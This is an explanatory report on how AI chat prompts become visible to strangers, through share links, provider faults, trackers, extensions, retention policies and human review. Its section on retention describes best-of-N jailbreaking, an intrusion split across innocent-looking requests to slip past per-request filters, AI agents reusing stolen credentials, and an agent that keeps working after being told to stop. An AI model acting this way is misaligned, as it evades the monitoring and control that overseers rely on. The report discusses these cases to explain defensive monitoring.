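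The six lists contained 2,286,501 different links, most of them bare domain names that could not carry a secret. The team removed these and known malicious sites, then had an AI model examine screenshots of the pages that might be private. They ran the model on their own servers so that the screenshots would not reach another company. The model flagged 4,417 pages. Of 300 checked by hand, 97% contained private information. After checking some of the pages the model had not flagged, the team estimated that it had missed about 1,200 more.

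Nearly a third of the flagged pages were for managing email subscriptions. These may reveal little more than an email address, but that is enough to start the password-reset attack that Positive Security described. Another 761 were login or verification pages. The worst cases included files marked as classified military documents and a visa application that showed the traveller's passport details and still had active editing controls.

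Unlike the studies of uploaded files, this one also tested whether strangers visited the scanned links. The team built decoy web pages, submitted their URLs to the six services as public scans and recorded the visits. The URLs contained paths that outsiders were very unlikely to guess, so the visitors almost certainly found them through the scanners. The pages received 2,710 visits from 1,081 IP addresses, excluding the first visit to each page, which the team assumed was the scanner's own. More than a third of the 2,710 visits came from IP addresses that a threat-reporting service had linked to suspicious activity.

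Most visitors appeared to be programs. Some submitted forms, and others tried to download backups and configuration files that did not exist, as attackers do when they probe a website. Visitors opened 14 decoy documents. But they showed no clear preference for addresses that looked sensitive, and security researchers also run programs that visit links. The team concluded that malicious actors may already be watching the lists, but it could not prove that anyone meant harm.

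Many of the links contained words such as "mail" or "click", or pointed to domains that mail filters use. This suggests that badly configured mail filters were still a major source of the links three years after Positive Security's report, although the team could not rule out people submitting links by hand. urlscan.io told the team that its blocklists, filters and report button had not prevented every leak, and that it planned to detect sensitive links automatically.

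In a pilot study that ended in April 2025, about 20% of the links on Cloudflare's public list included more than a domain name. The share fell to 1.7% after the researchers reported the problem, and they believe their report prompted the change.

Scanners could also hide links that probably lead to private pages. Mustafa and colleagues calculate that this would remove only about 0.24% of the links from the public lists, so defenders would lose very little. The calculation assumes that a scanner can recognise all of these links, but the team's own system missed about a fifth of them. Services may also hesitate to hide links because, as Mustafa says in *When Security Becomes a Risk Factor* (Theobald, 2026), a public list shows potential customers how fast and thorough the scanner is.

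Pulse Security argues that websites should not wait for the scanners to improve, because nobody can know how many tools collect links. In January 2026 it found patient details in a Dropbox file and a set of medical documents on Google Photos, both through urlscan.io. It also obtained OneDrive links from AlienVault OTX, a service for sharing information about threats. It mainly recommends that a link alone should not open anything sensitive. The website could ask the visitor to log in, or send a short-lived code to the email address that received the link.

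Links that expire after a few days or a few visits also help, but if a scanner publishes a link at once, others can use it until it expires. If a link allows only one visit, the mail filter's own check may use it up before the recipient clicks. Pulse Security sees no good fix for file-sharing links that people pass around freely, because the service doesn't know who the recipient is and so can't send them a code.

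## How have AI conversations become visible to strangers?

Links to shared chatbot conversations are among those for which Pulse Security saw no good fix. When a user presses the Share button, the service copies the conversation to a new web page with a long, random address, and anyone with the address can read it.

Share buttons have exposed far more conversations than any known break-in at an AI provider. Strangers have also gained access to prompts through faults in providers' systems and through companies that handle data on its way to or from the provider.

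### Share buttons

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, gave its users the least warning. According to Forbes (2025), pressing Share created a link to send to a friend, but it also let search engines list the page, and the interface did not mention this. In August 2025 Google estimated that its search engine listed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Nolan (2025) reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* that these conversations included hundreds of sensitive prompts, such as medical and psychological questions.

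After someone created a public link to a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI offered an unchecked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with smaller text explaining that web searches could then show the chat. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog*, still thought that people had good reason to be confused. They had to know that anyone who obtains an unguessable address can read the page, and that "web searches" meant Google and not ChatGPT's own search feature. Many people also click through any dialog without reading it. He argued that so few people would want their chats on Google that the rest might not imagine the box could mean that.

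In the summer of 2025, Fast Company found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google's results. None directly identified the user, but several contained details that would help a reader work out who it was, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI removed the checkbox that let shared chats appear in search results. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called the feature a "short-lived experiment" that gave people too many chances to share things by accident. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* also quotes him as saying that users had to opt in by choosing a chat and then ticking the box. Carbon Black had defended its uploads to VirusTotal in much the same way.

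OpenAI then worked to remove the pages from search engines, and nearly 50,000 conversations disappeared from Google. But a researcher had scraped a larger set of almost 100,000, which 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* examined. The set contained what appeared to be non-disclosure agreements and discussions of confidential contracts, so the clerk's question about her supplier would have been similar to other material in it.

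Other copies of the conversations also stayed online after the search results were deleted. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reported 110,000 ChatGPT conversations in the Wayback Machine, the web archive where Ramadan and colleagues also found private links. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* counted conversations from several chatbots. The two counts probably overlap, so they can't be added together.

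Meta's chatbot app published conversations directly in a feed, without the need for a link. When Meta launched the app in April 2025, it said the "Discover" feed would let people see how others used the chatbot, and promised that conversations would stay private unless users chose to share them there. A Share button in the corner of the chat window led to the feed (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By 12 June the feed contained confessions, medical information and legal dilemmas. Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) reported that some users seemed to think the button saved the chat privately.

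Meta then added a warning. According to CPO Magazine, users who tapped Share now saw a pop-up saying that the content could become public, and they had to press "Post to feed" to continue. In its petition *Meta* (2025), the Mozilla Foundation asked Meta to go further by using the phone's standard share menu, which people already understand, and notifying everyone who had already posted something. When Willison looked at the app in August, he found the wording very clear, though he noted that Meta might have changed it recently. He still thought the design was worse than OpenAI's, because among millions of users some will always press a button without understanding it.

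A year later, on the last weekend of July 2026, Reddit users noticed that a Google search limited to the address of Claude's sharing pages returned a long list of conversations, at least 200 according to TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details*. *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) notes that some reportedly contained cryptocurrency wallet keys, names and home addresses, and that Claude had already had the same problem in 2025. Google also listed artifacts, the documents and small apps that people make with Claude. Axios could still find these on Monday, after the conversations had disappeared from the results (*Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search*, 2026). They included business plans and a document on how to conduct a clinical trial, although Axios could not verify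 who had made them or whether they were genuine.

Anthropic and Google both denied responsibility for shared Claude chats appearing in search results. Anthropic said that it gave search engines no list of shared chats, and that a link could appear in results only if someone had posted it where a search engine would find it. Google told Horne (2026, *Ever shared a Claude chat?*) that website owners decide whether search engines may list their pages, and that it always follows their instructions.

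Both statements can be true, because a search engine can follow a link that a user posts on a forum. The website can still keep the page out of the results with a "noindex" instruction, which the major search engines obey. On 27 July a reporter for Search Engine Journal found conflicting rules for search engines on Claude's sharing pages, and noted that Anthropic's answer did not address them. Such a conflict can make noindex ineffective, because a search engine that is forbidden to open a page never reads the instruction on it and may list the address anyway.

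The exposed conversations soon disappeared from Google, but many of the links still worked for anyone who had saved them. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* now states that every shared page carries the noindex instruction. The company also warns that it can't stop a recipient from reposting a link, an archive from saving the page, or a search engine from ignoring the instruction. It advises users to share through public links only what they would post on the open web, which is almost the same as Google's rule for uploads to VirusTotal.

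ChatGPT's rules are similar. Anyone with a link shared from a personal account can open it, the user can't restrict it to named people, and it doesn't expire, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. A shared ChatGPT conversation can include uploaded files, while Claude leaves attachments out. Leaving out attachments would not have helped the clerk, who pasted the contract's text into her prompt.

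Business accounts are safer. Members of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans can't create public links, and a link from a ChatGPT business workspace opens only for people in that workspace. Both companies thus require a login, as Pulse Security recommended for sensitive pages. The remaining risk is that colleagues with a ChatGPT workspace link can see messages the user adds after sharing, whereas a link from a personal account shows only messages written before sharing.

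A shared chat resembles a public scan on urlscan.io because both let strangers find a private page through a setting that is easy to misunderstand. However, the chat user pressed a button to share the page, while mail filters submitted many of the scanned links without anyone's permission.

### Faults at the provider

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Careful use of the Share button would not have protected DeepSeek's users. The researchers had first searched for the company's internet-facing machines and found about 30 subdomains, most of them harmless, such as the chatbot's own page and a status page. They then checked less common network ports, two of which led to the database.

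One table in DeepSeek's database held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January, including chat messages in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services. Wiz's researchers could run database commands from an ordinary web browser, and, depending on how DeepSeek had configured the database, an attacker might also have copied passwords and files from the server. Wiz only listed what was there and told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database. The number of log entries doesn't show how many users the fault affected, because each entry doesn't necessarily represent a separate conversation. Wiz did not report whether anyone else had found the database first.

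In October 2026 researchers at Parameter Labs reported a flaw in ChatGPT that put the reader of a shared conversation at risk, rather than its author. An attacker could hide a program in a public conversation that contained a chart and send the link to a victim. If she opened the link while logged in, ChatGPT's website ran the program, which could copy all her private chats to the attacker's server and act in her name. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), the researchers reported the flaw on 18 October, and OpenAI had fixed it by 26 October. The researchers had tested the attack only on their own accounts, and OpenAI paid them $5,000.

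Both faults show what a stranger could have read. HD Moore, a security researcher, tested whether strangers were actually reading prompts. According to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained a different fake secret, such as a server password, a unique web address or a key to an empty Amazon cloud account. Moore sent each secret to only one provider and controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use it, so when someone tried a secret, he knew where it had leaked.

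He concluded that intruders had broken into three providers without the companies noticing. His evidence is stronger than that from the decoy pages Mustafa and colleagues submitted to link scanners, at least where someone tried a password or a key, because a provider's own software might open a web address automatically, but there is no reason for it to log in to a stranger's server.

DeepSeek's database has no good counterpart among the scanner cases, because VirusTotal lets paying customers search its stored files anyway.

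### Companies in between

Many chatbot websites contain trackers, small programs from advertising and analytics companies that report what visitors do. A tracker commonly reads the page's title, which on a chatbot site is usually a generated summary of what the user asked. If the clerk's chat were called "Supplier price increase clauses", the tracker would report that title.

In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Between 6 and 20 May 2026 they tested the websites of 42 chatbots, 25 general and 17 specialised in education, health or legal questions. They created accounts, accepted any cookie requests, typed in prepared questions and recorded everything the browser sent to other companies. On the general sites they asked about the weather and then for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood. On the health sites, one question described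 symptoms of anxiety and an interest in medication.

Trackers received conversation titles from 21 of the 42 sites, and the user's exact words from nine. Among the general chatbots, 13 leaked part of a conversation, and 11 of these also sent the user's email address, so the tracking company could connect the topic to a person. Bekos and colleagues think the trackers mostly collect the titles inadvertently, by the same method they use on every other website. They tested free accounts from one location in the United States, and users who refuse cookies or have business accounts may be less exposed.

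Responding to an earlier report on trackers, the blogger ndurner argued in *LeakyLM* that the evidence about ChatGPT and Claude was narrower than the report's headlines suggested. Trackers received page titles, chat URLs and email addresses or their hashes from the two services, but not the text of conversations. The correction is fair, though a title can itself be sensitive if the chat is about an illness or a lawsuit. Class actions against OpenAI and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, allege that trackers on their sites passed on the context of users' conversations.

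When another company holds such data, that company's security matters too. In November 2025 OpenAI told customers that an attacker had copied data from Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used OpenAI's website for developers. The data included developers' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no prompts or API keys. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. The theft did little harm because Mixpanel had received only limited data. A similar theft from a company that collects conversation titles would reveal what people had asked.

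Some companies, such as 302.ai, sit between the user and the model, offering customers other companies' AI models. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found that one of 302.ai's online storage folders was open to the public, with 17.6 million files and more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026) reported that the files included business documents and customer support logs about sex dolls. People who wrote to that support service had probably never heard of 302.ai. The model makers' promises about storage would not have protected them, since the open folder belonged to 302.ai. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reported no confirmed case of anyone misusing the access. Moore's experiment also found resellers that logged the prompts passing through them.

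AI agents share data with more recipients. The outside tools they call receive part of the prompt and handle it under their own rules, and the user may not know which tools the agent chose. In September 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* that agents had left screenshots containing technology companies' sensitive data publicly accessible. An agent asked to check an attachment could even upload it to a public scanner, which would expose the file in both of the ways the clerk's contract was.

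These companies are intermediaries, as Carbon Black was when it forwarded customers' files to VirusTotal, although Carbon Black's customers had at least turned the sharing on.

Browser extensions often give the user no such choice. In December 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that Urban VPN Proxy, an extension that hides a user's location, was copying conversations from ten AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Schneier quotes the main findings in *Urban VPN Proxy Surreptitiously Intercepts AI Chats*. The extension had a separate script for each service and captured every prompt, whether or not the VPN was running. Collection was on by default, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension. Because the copying happens in the user's browser, the provider can't prevent it by protecting its servers better or deleting its logs sooner.

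The biggest difference between scanners and AI providers is that VirusTotal sells access to files that people upload, while no AI provider is known to sell outsiders access to its users' prompts. But data companies now sell prompts that they obtained in other ways. SC Media describes research by Lee S. Dryburgh, who found that free browser extensions, such as ad blockers and VPNs, could copy both sides of a conversation by replacing the functions a web page uses to send and receive data. The conversations went into a searchable database that customers paid to access.

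Dryburgh made 205 searches on one such platform, run by a company that helps brands appear in chatbots' answers. He retrieved about 490 different prompts in 20 sensitive categories, from at least 435 people. The platform had replaced users' identities with pseudonyms but kept the full conversations, which often contained names, birth dates, medical details and immigration status.

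## How long do AI providers keep prompts, and why?

Wiz's researchers would have found far less in DeepSeek's open database if the company had deleted each chat message after replying. A provider's retention period, the time between receiving a prompt and deleting it, therefore limits how much a fault, a reviewer or a court order can expose.

### Retention by account type

ChatGPT keeps regular chats, including archived ones, in a user's account until the user deletes them or their employer's retention policy removes them. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days.

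OpenAI may keep a deleted chat for longer if security or the law requires it. It also does not promise to delete a chat that it has already "de-identified" and separated from the account. De-identification may protect the clerk better than it protects her employer, because the contract may still describe her supplier's prices after her name is removed.

Providers may also keep temporary chats for days or weeks. OpenAI does not train on them while they remain temporary, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Google kept temporary chats in the Gemini app for 72 hours under its 2025 terms.

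The table gives the main periods. Google's figures, and Anthropic's for consumer chats, come from the terms the companies published in 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months, unless the user picks another period |
| Consumer chats used for training | De-identified copies can outlast deletion | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years for chats that reviewers have seen |
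| API prompts on standard terms | Up to 30 days | 30 days | 55 days |

Providers can keep flagged prompts much longer. Anthropic may keep them for up to two years. OpenAI may keep prompts for more than 30 days when the law requires it, or when it considers this reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. It gives no maximum.

OpenAI's API settings are easy to misread. Its newer Responses interface saves each reply for at least 30 days by default so that a program can continue the conversation later. Developers can turn this off with the "store" setting, but doing so does not affect the abuse-monitoring log.

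Anthropic's developer documentation is also confusing about how long the company keeps prompts. Anthropic writes there that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for "covered models" (its most capable ones). Yet the settings page for business customers labels 30-day retention "standard". Anthropic has also told customers without zero data retention (ZDR) that its 30-day rule for covered models changed nothing for them, which makes sense only if it was already keeping their prompts for about that long. Customers who need certainty will have to check their contracts.

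In Anthropic's business chat apps, the customer chooses how long to keep conversations. Anthropic also offers businesses a Compliance API for monitoring how their staff use Claude. For that purpose, it stores transcripts of sessions that Claude Code and Cowork, its agent for office work, run on employees' own machines. It keeps these transcripts for six years unless the organisation has set a shorter period for its conversations. An employee who has heard that Anthropic deletes prompts after 30 days might not expect this.

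### What zero data retention covers

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider stores no copy of the prompt or the reply. Consumers cannot get it, even by paying. OpenAI requires businesses to apply for it, accept extra conditions and take responsibility for their users' conduct. Once approved, a business can use ZDR for all its projects or only some.

OpenAI also offers approved customers Modified Abuse Monitoring, a weaker option than Zero Data Retention (ZDR). Both keep prompts out of the abuse-monitoring log, but ZDR also forces the "store" setting off. Customers with Modified Abuse Monitoring can still use every feature that stores data.

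Customers request zero data retention (ZDR) from Anthropic's sales team, and Anthropic enables it for one organisation at a time. ZDR does not carry over to organisations the customer later creates under the same account. It also does not cover prompts typed into Anthropic's Console (the website where developers manage their accounts) or the chat apps in its Team and Enterprise plans. Claude Code on the Enterprise plan has its own version of ZDR, which customers must qualify for separately.

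Even with ZDR, several features store data, because they could not work otherwise:

- **Files.** Both companies keep a file uploaded through their file-storage interfaces until the customer deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the customer set. Anthropic does not store a PDF sent inside an ordinary request under ZDR.
- **Conversations and threads.** OpenAI stores these until the developer deletes them. For threads in its older Assistants interface, the deletion takes another 30 days.
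- **Background jobs.** OpenAI saves the reply to a background request on disk for about ten minutes, so that the customer's program can collect it. Anthropic keeps data from batch jobs, which process many requests together, for 29 days.
- **Code and agents.** Anthropic may keep data from its code-execution tool for up to 30 days. When it hosts a customer's agents, it keeps their transcripts until the customer deletes them.

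In most cases nothing stops a ZDR customer from using these features. Anthropic describes using them as a choice to step outside the arrangement, but a programmer may not know she is making that choice. For example, versions of Anthropic's web search tool since February 2026 filter results by running code, which stores data, so they fall outside ZDR unless the developer turns the filtering off. Someone who updates the tool could unintentionally move her company's searches out of ZDR, much as a new default in XSOAR made private link scans public.

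Anthropic could warn zero data retention (ZDR) customers when they try to use a feature that their agreement does not cover. It already shows an error message for most such features to customers who handle patient data under HIPAA, the American health privacy law. ZDR customers have to check a long table.

Nor does ZDR override the provider's safety systems. Anthropic's two-year limit for flagged conversations applies to ZDR customers as well.

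### The case for keeping prompts

OpenAI shares Anthropic's view that a provider can't detect some misuse by examining one request at a time. Anthropic's simplest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request and hopes that the model will answer one. If each variation has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A filter that judges each request separately has by definition missed the successful one, but the attempt is obvious to a provider that can see all 200 together.

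An attacker who sends 200 variations in an hour will stand out within that hour, so this example does not show that a provider needs to keep prompts for a month. An attack split into ordinary-looking steps over days or weeks is a better argument for keeping them that long.

Imagine that one user in 10,000 is planning to break into a company. Over two weeks he sends four requests from different accounts:

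1. He asks which versions of a file-transfer program have a known security flaw.
2. He asks for a script that reports which version each server on a list is running.
3. He asks what a common security product records when someone logs in remotely.
4. He asks for a polite letter telling a company that someone has copied its files and will publish them on Friday.

System administrators routinely ask the first three questions, and a consultant might want the letter for a training exercise. Suppose each request is only ten times as common among intruders as among other users. Any one of them raises the chance that the sender is an intruder from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000, so a provider that blocked everyone who sent it would turn away about 1,000 innocent people for each intruder. But if the provider can tell that the same person sent all four, and the requests are independent pieces of evidence,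 the four factors of ten multiply to 10,000, which raises the chance to about 1 in 2.

The real chance would be lower, because the requests are not independent. A consultant who tests companies' security might well send all four. The pattern therefore justifies a closer look but not an accusation. But the provider can notice the pattern only if it can link the accounts and still has a record of the first request when the fourth arrives.

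Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters a similar example, reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

In September, Anthropic also reported a real attack against roughly 50 organisations, which Pogorelec (2026) summarises in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. An AI agent handed parts of the work to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

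Providers have reason to monitor even the ZDR customers they have approved. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse Anthropic has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. A thief who uses a bank's API key looks like the bank, and only a change in the pattern of requests might reveal him. Anthropic and OpenAI also want to catch agents that misbehave without any human attacker. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop.

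Keeping the full text of prompts lets the provider search them for threats it learns about later. If it learns three weeks after a request that a particular server belongs to an attacker, it can search stored prompts for the server's address. The provider could perhaps have software score each request on arrival, then save the score and delete the text. But the score would reflect only what the software checked for that day, so it would be of little help in a later search. The systems both companies have since designed still keep the text of prompts, although the customer can hold it.

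The argument for keeping prompts is sound, but outsiders can't tell how much retention achieves in practice. When they announced their policies, neither company said how many attacks it had caught only by comparing requests. Anthropic also didn't explain why it chose 30 days.

### The dispute of 2026

Business customers with zero data retention (ZDR) had come to expect it on new models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic introduced an exception to ZDR for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the first covered models. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology. Fable is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos.

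Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* announced that the company would now keep all prompts sent to these models for 30 days, on every platform that offered them. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn retention on to use Fable 5; otherwise, Anthropic's servers refused their requests. On Anthropic's own platform, they could turn it on for a single workspace, a separate area within their account, and keep ZDR everywhere else. On Microsoft's cloud, they needed a separate subscription to do this. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's agent platform, the stored prompts stayed with the cloud company.

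The rule changed little for everyone else, because Anthropic already kept prompts from consumers and from businesses without ZDR. It mainly affected the customers who had made the most effort to avoid retention.

Anthropic argued that it was being deliberately cautious with a new class of model. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explained that Fable's safeguards let the company offer the model widely, and that the company wanted to look for patterns of misuse those safeguards might miss.

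Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that many regulated businesses, including banks, healthcare providers and law firms, could not adopt the models under the rule, and that Microsoft restricted their use inside the company. Willing also writes that storing such data violates the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This is too strong as a general statement, because the GDPR sets no fixed limit of less than 30 days. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* more cautiously calls retention by the provider "awkward to sign off" under the law.

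The practical objections were stronger. Customers told Anthropic that whenever another company holds their data, they have to notify all their own customers and update contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see certain documents, such as privileged legal material or drug safety reports. They train and clear their own staff to read these documents, and Anthropic's reviewers would not have that clearance. Such obligations could prevent a bank from accepting 30 days of storage even if it trusted Anthropic completely.

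In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called the rule "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers" used to zero retention. It thought the rule could harm its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but considered it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

A week later, on 19 August, Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, declined to follow and promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering ZDR as its models became more capable. It agreed with Anthropic that checking each interaction separately was no longer enough. Its answer was Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns in prompts that the customer stores and OpenAI's staff can't read.

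OpenAI argued that compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and with their promises to the people they serve. According to The Next Web, The Wall Street Journal interpreted the announcement as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was among the businesses testing the system.

At that point OpenAI had only a preview, and planned to begin the wider rollout and publish the technical details in September. Anthropic had released its model in June and needed a safeguard it could use immediately. But OpenAI's promise also covered stronger models. According to Willing, OpenAI was preparing to launch Astra, which it expected to have "critical" hacking abilities.

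On 1 September Anthropic changed course and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which also keeps stored prompts on infrastructure that the customer controls. It had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including security chiefs from the largest American banks. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR.

Anthropic still maintained that a provider must be able to compare data over a meaningful period, but it changed its position on who should hold the data. The temporary arrangement is harder to reconcile with its earlier statements, because Anthropic had called retention essential in August and a few weeks later let some customers go without it for months. It could reply that it chooses those customers, that its real-time filters still check every request, and that it can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it.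 But approving a customer does little about stolen credentials, which Anthropic had named as one of its reasons for retention.

### Who the rule still binds

Willing's headline overstates the change, because 30-day retention remains the default for covered models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic added the two newest on 9 November. The rule doesn't apply to other Claude models, so a ZDR customer can use one of those instead.

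If the clerk's employer has a standard business agreement and she gives the contract to Fable 5.2, Anthropic or its cloud partner will keep the contract for at least 30 days. Consumers can't avoid retention either, because zero data retention (ZDR) has never covered their accounts.

Existing ZDR customers need Anthropic's permission. Anthropic or the cloud company contacts those it considers eligible, and others can apply through a form. The temporary option covers a customer's own internal business applications. A company that sells a product built on Claude can offer ZDR to its business customers only on terms agreed with Anthropic. The option covers only the three Fable models, so it does not extend to partners who use Mythos.

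Eligible organisations can now switch to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in late November. Pogorelec reported that it worked on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. According to Anthropic's documentation, customers can use it with all six covered models, including Mythos. Customers who adopt it no longer leave their prompts with Anthropic, but they must store the prompts themselves and pay for the storage.

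OpenAI has no general rule like Anthropic's, but in its developer documentation it reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for specific customers, after telling them in writing. It can then keep their prompts in encrypted logs on its own systems. Its staff may not read these logs unless the law requires it. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep the prompts that its software flags as possible violations and have its staff read them.

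## Who reads prompts during safety review?

When a provider's software flags a prompt, an employee may read it. The employee's decision can lead to a closed account, a message to a parent or a visit from the police.

### From automated flag to police report

*Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how OpenAI's software examines what users write and how they behave. The software could, for example, examine a novelist's question to ChatGPT about how a character might attack a crowded railway station. It uses classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), AI models that reason about the content, blocklists, and hash matching, which compares fingerprints much as a malware scanner's hash lookup does.

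If the software flags the novelist's conversation, a trained reviewer assesses the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in her behaviour over time. OpenAI considers this necessary because software can detect a worrying signal without identifying what the user meant. One flagged message can therefore lead a stranger to read a lot of other text, perhaps several chapters of the novel.

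A reviewer who thinks the conversation is harmless can dismiss it or move it down the queue. If the user has seriously broken the rules, OpenAI disables her account, may ban any others she has and tries to stop her from opening new ones. She can appeal, and staff then review the decision. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates for longer and uses structured criteria to judge the risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

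Most of the people whose conversations reviewers read are probably innocent, even if the software that flags the conversations is very accurate. For example, a chatbot might have 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. If the software catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users, reviewers will receive about 10,090 accounts, and fewer than one in 100 will belong to an attacker. To catch the other ten, the provider would probably have to flag many more innocent people.

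OpenAI may also notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. These parents can't read the conversations, and OpenAI says it tells them only what they need to keep the teenager safe. In July 2026 it extended the notices to cases where a teenager breaks its rules on violence, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*.

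### Who may look

OpenAI limits how much user information its reviewers can see and requires them to work in secure systems and keep what they read confidential. Its post does not give the number of reviewers or say whether any work for outside companies.

Anthropic is more specific about its covered models. Only a small group of approved reviewers can read stored conversations. The system logs each time they open one, and they can't alter or suppress the log. It would record a reviewer who looked up a celebrity's chats out of curiosity, but it wouldn't stop them, and it protects customers only if somebody checks it. Eligible organisations can add their own audit logs.

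Google warns that people review some Gemini chats, which leaves users partly responsible for protecting their own information. Leaving out confidential details removes most of the risk from review, but a user with a medical question may have to describe her symptoms to get a useful answer.

Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) get the strictest limits on staff access. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, OpenAI staff learn only the type and severity of the activity its software flags. The customer investigates the alert in its own systems and can show OpenAI the content, for instance to appeal against a decision.

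### Contractors who read ordinary chats

Companies also pay people to read chats to improve the chatbot, whether or not the chats have been flagged. In 2025, Business Insider interviewed four contract workers who had read conversations with Meta's chatbot for this purpose. According to *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025), Meta had hired them through Alignerr and Outlier, two companies that supply human reviewers for AI training.

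Contractors at Meta said they repeatedly saw users' names, phone numbers and email addresses. Two of them had seen selfies that users sent to the chatbot, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*.

Users typed in many of these details themselves, although Meta's privacy policy discourages it. In some cases, Meta gave the contractors background on the user, such as a name, location and hobbies, to help the chatbot personalise its replies. The Hans India's *Meta Contractors Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data* attributes this to documents that Business Insider reviewed.

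Meta replied that it deliberately limits the personal information contractors see and has procedures for handling sensitive data. It added, according to Fortune China (2025), that contractors on personalisation projects may see certain personal information, as its privacy policy and AI terms allow. Four workers are too few to show how often reviewers see such information, but Meta's reply confirms that some may see it.

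For the clerk, human review of sampled ordinary chats is probably a bigger risk than safety review, because a supplier contract is unlikely to trigger a classifier that looks for violence. If she used a consumer chatbot whose maker samples chats this way, a contractor could read her supplier's prices, much as a Kaspersky analyst in 2014 read secret documents that their owner had not meant to send.

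### Images that providers must report

American law requires OpenAI and other providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation that passes them on to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives a total of 126,597 reports for January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. One person may be behind several reports, so the total is not a count of offenders.

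The duty also explains why OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible abuse material, even for customers with ZDR. The exception is narrow, but the software can flag images by mistake. If a hospital with ZDR sent a photograph of a child's rash and the software flagged it, OpenAI would store the photograph and a member of staff would look at it. The hospital would have to explain this to the child's parents, even though it had chosen the strictest arrangement on offer.

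The exception is easier to defend than Anthropic's 30-day rule for covered models because it applies to individual flagged images rather than every prompt. The provider also has to examine an image somehow before it can decide whether to report it.

### Conversations in published threat reports

Some users' conversations end up in public reports. OpenAI publishes accounts of scams and propaganda campaigns it has found on its services, drawing on what the banned users asked ChatGPT to do. These reports help other companies and the public recognise the same tricks.

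OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reproduces a golf-themed message from a "pig butchering" network, a fraud in which criminals win victims' trust before taking their money. The network had posted the message as a reply to a stranger on Facebook, so it was already public.

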